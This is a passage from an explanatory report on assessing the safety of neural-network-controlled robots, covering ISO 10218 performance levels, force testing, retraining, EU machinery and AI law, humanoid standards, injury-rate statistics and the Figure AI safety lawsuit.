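A crushed finger counts as a serious injury, and a worker at the bench is highly exposed to the hazard. If the arm moves slowly along a familiar path, the worker can usually pull a hand away, so the required level is PL d. A learned arm that changes direction without warning is harder to avoid, and a cautious assessor might require PL e, which allows only a tenth as many dangerous failures. Lowering the speed until the worker can get out of the way would probably cost less than building every safety function to PL e.

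### Choosing the safety functions

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d for nearly every safety function, and an architecture in which no single fault disables the function. The new part 2 lists the functions separately and gives each a default level, as IBF Solutions describes. To depart from a default, an integrator has to carry out and document a fuller risk assessment.

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
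|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous motion when someone presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous motion when a protective device triggers | PL d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when a technician releases or squeezes a hand-held switch | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below 250 millimetres per second | PL d |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button. The 2025 edition also calls for a normal stop, which halts the robot at the end of a shift without dropping its load. One aim is to keep people from using the emergency stop for this.

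Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I is for arms too weak to pose a significant hazard. Their safety functions usually need only PL b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours. The manufacturer must measure the highest force the arm can exert, using a method set out in an annex. All other arms, including the vast majority of industrial robots, are in Class II. The bench arm almost certainly belongs there, since even a light research arm can press steadily with more than 170 newtons. The class depends on what the machine can do, so replacing the program with a neural network does not change it.

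Engineers calculate a performance level mainly from the failure rates of components. Suppose a stop circuit has two channels that each fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the system tests both every 24 hours. Two independent failures would coincide about twice per billion hours. But if 2 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating, the circuit fails about 200 times per billion hours. That rate is within PL d, and shared causes account for nearly all of it.

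This calculation works because manufacturers can test thousands of identical relays until they fail. When a network fails to detect a hand, usually nothing has worn out or broken. How often it misses a hand depends on what is in the camera's view, so that rate can't be looked up in a table of component failure rates.

A performance level (PL) applies to a single safety function, so a PL d rating for a humanoid's emergency stop does not apply to the whole robot.

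### Measuring force and pressure

The integrator next measures the force and pressure of the contacts on the list. The usual instrument has a force sensor behind a spring that matches the stiffness of the body part, with a rubber pad in front to imitate soft tissue. A pressure-sensitive film on the pad records where the load concentrates. For the trapped hand, the integrator fixes the instrument to the bench top, drives the gripper into it at working speed and compares the readings with the force and pressure limits.

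A fixed instrument cannot recoil, so it overstates the force on a body part that is free to move. The two-mass model gives the correction:

force on a free body part = measured force × √(m_human / (m_robot + m_human))

For the 4-kilogram arm moving at half a metre per second, the model predicts a reading of about 158 newtons at the chest's stiffness and 274 at the hand's. The correction lowers the chest force only to 151 newtons, but the hand force to 99. An integrator who forgot the correction would slow the arm unnecessarily wherever it could hit only a free hand. Applying the correction to a trapped hand would let the arm press almost three times too hard.

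With the fixed program, measuring six contacts three times each takes 18 measurements, or an hour and a half at five minutes each. The program repeats the same motions, so the results remain valid for the rest of the arm's working life if its brakes, padding and other parts stay in good condition.

The same approach soon becomes impractical for the learned policy. Suppose the gripper could trap a hand anywhere in an area of 60 by 40 centimetres. A grid of 5-centimetre squares has 96 positions. With three elbow poses and four orientations of the housing, there are 1,152 combinations, and measuring each three times would take 288 hours. These tests would still leave out differences in speed and height, and the robot might move into a pose between the ones tested.

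It is better to measure only the worst collision the safety functions allow, at the highest permitted speed, in the heaviest pose within the restricted space and with the sharpest exposed edge. A short test program can drive the arm into the measuring instrument without running the policy. If this collision passes, gentler ones should pass too, so the number of measurements is again small.

An almost straight arm can press very hard while moving slowly, so the workspace limits should exclude that pose or the torque limits should account for it. The policy can also move its target after contact and make the arm push harder. The test that holds the gripper back with a force gauge must therefore use the actual policy, in several poses and for several seconds.

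### Validating the finished robot

Verification checks that each function meets its specification. For example, if the speed monitor should trigger at 250 millimetres per second, the integrator commands 260 and confirms that the arm stops. Validation checks that the complete installation reduces the risk as intended, with the real tray, housing and worker's chair in place. Part 1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. The integrator needs these measurements to place a scanner or light curtain.

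The integrator can test a programmed arm by running its whole program at full speed and then introducing faults, such as a disconnected sensor cable or a jammed gate switch. A robot run by a neural network also needs tests with a covered camera, a frozen image and a late action chunk. The arm should stay within its limits in every case.

A stricter test is to replace the policy with software that sends the worst commands it can, such as requesting full speed toward the bench, jumping between distant targets or continuing to push against the force sensor. An arm that stays within its speed, force and workspace limits during this test should also stay within them under any network the integrator later installs. This result is stronger evidence than thousands of successful deliveries because it does not depend on the policy being trustworthy.

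The method works only for limits that separate, safety-rated equipment enforces. The integrator has to test a camera-based safety filter statistically, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

### Retraining the network

When a technician moves one taught point on a programmed arm, the integrator can re-measure only the contacts before and after that point. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter, and no part of the network corresponds neatly to one stretch of the path. A developer who adds demonstrations to improve the grasp at the tray may therefore also change how fast the arm approaches the worker's palm.

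When a new network replaces the old one, any part of the assessment that relied on the old network's behaviour has to be repeated. For example, if the integrator allowed a higher speed because the old policy had always slowed down near hands, that evidence doesn't apply to the new network. The force-gauge test also has to be repeated, because retraining can change how hard the arm pushes back. Results based on rated speed, force and workspace limits remain valid if the new network uses the same gripper and handles the same objects.

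A sensible integrator would therefore lock the network's version and require these tests before anyone installs another. The new part 1 also sets requirements for cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, which matters for a robot that downloads its networks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Under the regulation, the person responsible for a "substantial modification" to a machine can become its legal manufacturer. The term covers physical and digital changes made after the machine has gone on sale or into use. A change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new guards, protective devices or similar measures. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists this definition among the main changes and notes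 that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

Under this definition, a robot with a retrained network remains the same product if the manufacturer planned regular updates and each stays within the assessed limits. If the pump factory retrains the arm to pass scrapers and their edges require a guard, the factory has probably made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's duties. An update that makes the arm quicker within its existing speed limit is harder to classify. The factory would have to show that the risk has not increased, which is easy only if the original assessment assumed the highest permitted speed.

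### Neural networks in safety functions under European law

The two parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. A manufacturer that follows them can therefore presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover. The Directive will apply for only a few more months, so anyone selling a robot from January 2027 should check whether the European Commission has also listed the standards under the Machinery Regulation.

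According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, the Regulation requires an outside assessment for six categories of machinery. One is safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and another is machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only networks that keep learning in use, or it could also include those that stopped learning after development. Most machine-learning systems in use are of the second kind.

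The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, which covers only networks that keep learning, since a frozen network no longer evolves. The purpose of an outside assessment favours the broad reading, because a frozen person detector is just as opaque and as dependent on its training images as one that continues to learn. A manufacturer planning to use a frozen detector to trigger stops would be wise to budget for an outside assessment.

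The bench policy should fall outside the category on either reading, because the rated safety controller performs the safety functions and the policy only generates motion. This gives developers a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep the policy separate from the safety controller. The Regulation also says that a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Using separate equipment to enforce a restricted space is a direct way to meet the limit on movement space.

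The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of obligations for AI safety components in machinery. In 2026, lawmakers removed these products from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU gave the package final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

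Ståhl and Romani (2026), officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object to this delay in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Without a record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, the driver cannot show what went wrong. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

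The concern is strongest for frozen networks. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a frozen braking network could avoid both the compulsory outside assessment and, until the new safeguards are in place, the AI Act's high-risk rules. The manufacturer would still have a general duty to make the machine safe, but it could be the only one to check the network.

Technical guidance is also at an early stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies AI by its role in relation to a safety function and by how well existing safety methods apply to it. A network that decides when to stop the robot is in a more demanding category than one that only affects how often a separate stop function has to act. The bench policy is the second kind, since an erratic policy would trigger more protective stops. The report contains no requirements that a product can pass or fail, but its companion,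 ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply them.

### Mobile, balancing and household robots

ISO 10218 suits the bench arm because the arm is fixed in place in a factory closed to the public. Part 2 does not cover consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, or the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Other standards cover some of these machines, but several are still drafts.

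| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a workplace | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Published in 2025 |
| Balancing robot in a workplace | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Other mobile robot in a workplace | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Service robot outside industry | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, with a revision drafted in 2024 |

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap, noting that such robots were already in use. A working group had a draft in June 2025. By June 2026 the draft had reached ISO's committee consultation, with the wider enquiry and final approval still to come. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard once it is finished.

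The draft covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that could become unstable without power. It excludes any robot whose speed and direction are entirely under a human operator's control, so it could exclude a humanoid that someone is steering remotely but cover the same robot once a neural network takes over. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2 will cover installing it in a workplace, where the integrator has to decide how close people may come.

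Until both parts exist, a factory that wants a humanoid has no dedicated standard to test it against. It has to assemble its own safety case, as Ding and colleagues at Siemens did when they calculated stopping times and restricted their robot's route. Two factories with the same robot could therefore reach different conclusions, and neither would have an agreed test for the risk of the robot falling on someone.

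### Task success and injury rates

Robot developers usually report how often a robot completes its task. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This is impressive for a real production line, but the success rate does not measure injuries, since a robot can brush against someone and still complete its task, or fail because it stopped to avoid contact.

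Task success affects safety indirectly. At 500 deliveries a shift, a robot with a 96 per cent success rate fails 20 times. If a worker has to reach into the robot's workspace after half of those failures, that adds ten reaches a shift, often to clear a jam or pick up a dropped part. Judging by the accident records, these seem to be among the most dangerous moments.

To measure safety directly, an assessor has to count harmful events and the hours in which they could have happened. If such events occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λ × n is about 3. After n hours without a harmful event, the assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that:

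rate of harmful events ≤ 3 / n

| Hours without a harmful event | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (one robot, one shift a day for a year) | 1 in about 670 hours |
| 65,000 | 1 in about 22,000 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours |

Even if Agility's robots injured nobody in their 65,000 hours of operation, that record could rule out only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours. The robots also spent most of those hours behind barriers.

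Demonstrating a rate of one harmful event per million hours takes 3 million hours of testing without such an event. A fleet of 100 robots, each working two shifts a day, or about 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years. One harmful event during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The formula also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If a developer retrains the network every week, about 18,000 robots would have to run day and night to reach 3 million hours before the next update. Evidence from earlier versions still has some value, but the developer needs a reason to believe that the new network is at least as safe as the old one.

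Assessors can shorten a test by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. At the bench, the worker's hand is in the arm's path five times in an eight-hour shift. A test rig could put a dummy hand there once a minute. If the arm avoided it 3,000 times in a row, the same formula would put the miss rate at no more than one in 1,000. The test would take 50 hours, while the same number of encounters would take 4,800 hours of ordinary work. But at five encounters a shift, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a collision every 1,600 hours on average. The result also depends on how closely the test reproduces the sleeves, gloves and sudden movements of real workers.

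Testing by exposure can show that a policy makes collisions uncommon, but it is unlikely to show that they are rare enough to allow the robot to use dangerous force. The rated limits avoid this problem because the assessor can calculate their reliability from that of their parts, then measure the effects of a collision.

Comparing the observed injury rate with a performance level also needs care, because a failed stop hurts someone only if a person is in the robot's way.

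### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit over test results illustrates how much a force measurement depends on its context. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

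Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes the complaint in more detail. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot exerted more than 20 times the force of the human pain threshold, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. According to Gruendel, the company dropped a certification of the emergency stop and scaled back a safety plan after showing it to investors. He had received a raise and a favourable review weeks before he lost his job, and he says the company gave "change in business direction" as the reason.

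Figure denies the allegations. In a statement that Landes added to *The Steel-Door Warning* on 23 April 2026, the company said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. The claims were evidently still unproven then. According to the same update, Gruendel did not file a federal whistleblower lawsuit, although Kalil describes the case as a whistleblower retaliation case in federal court. Both accounts could be correct if the retaliation claim rests on state law.

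Press accounts also differ on the depth of the gash. Kalil and Landes give it as a quarter of an inch, while Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives three-quarters and reports that the forces were more than double those needed to break a skull. None of these accounts states the robot's speed, the part of the body the test represented or whether the target could recoil.

Without those details, the alleged forces are hard to interpret. If the pain threshold was close to the 65 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the face, 20 times as much is 1,300 newtons. In the DLR simulations, a 14-kilogram arm moving at 2 metres per second pressed on a trapped jaw with 1,200 newtons. A full-sized humanoid could very likely exceed that at full speed. It matters more whether anything reliably kept the robot from moving at full speed when an employee was within reach. Gruendel's allegations about missing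 barriers and the emergency stop are more relevant to this than the peak force is, and a court could test them against design records, certificates and incident reports.
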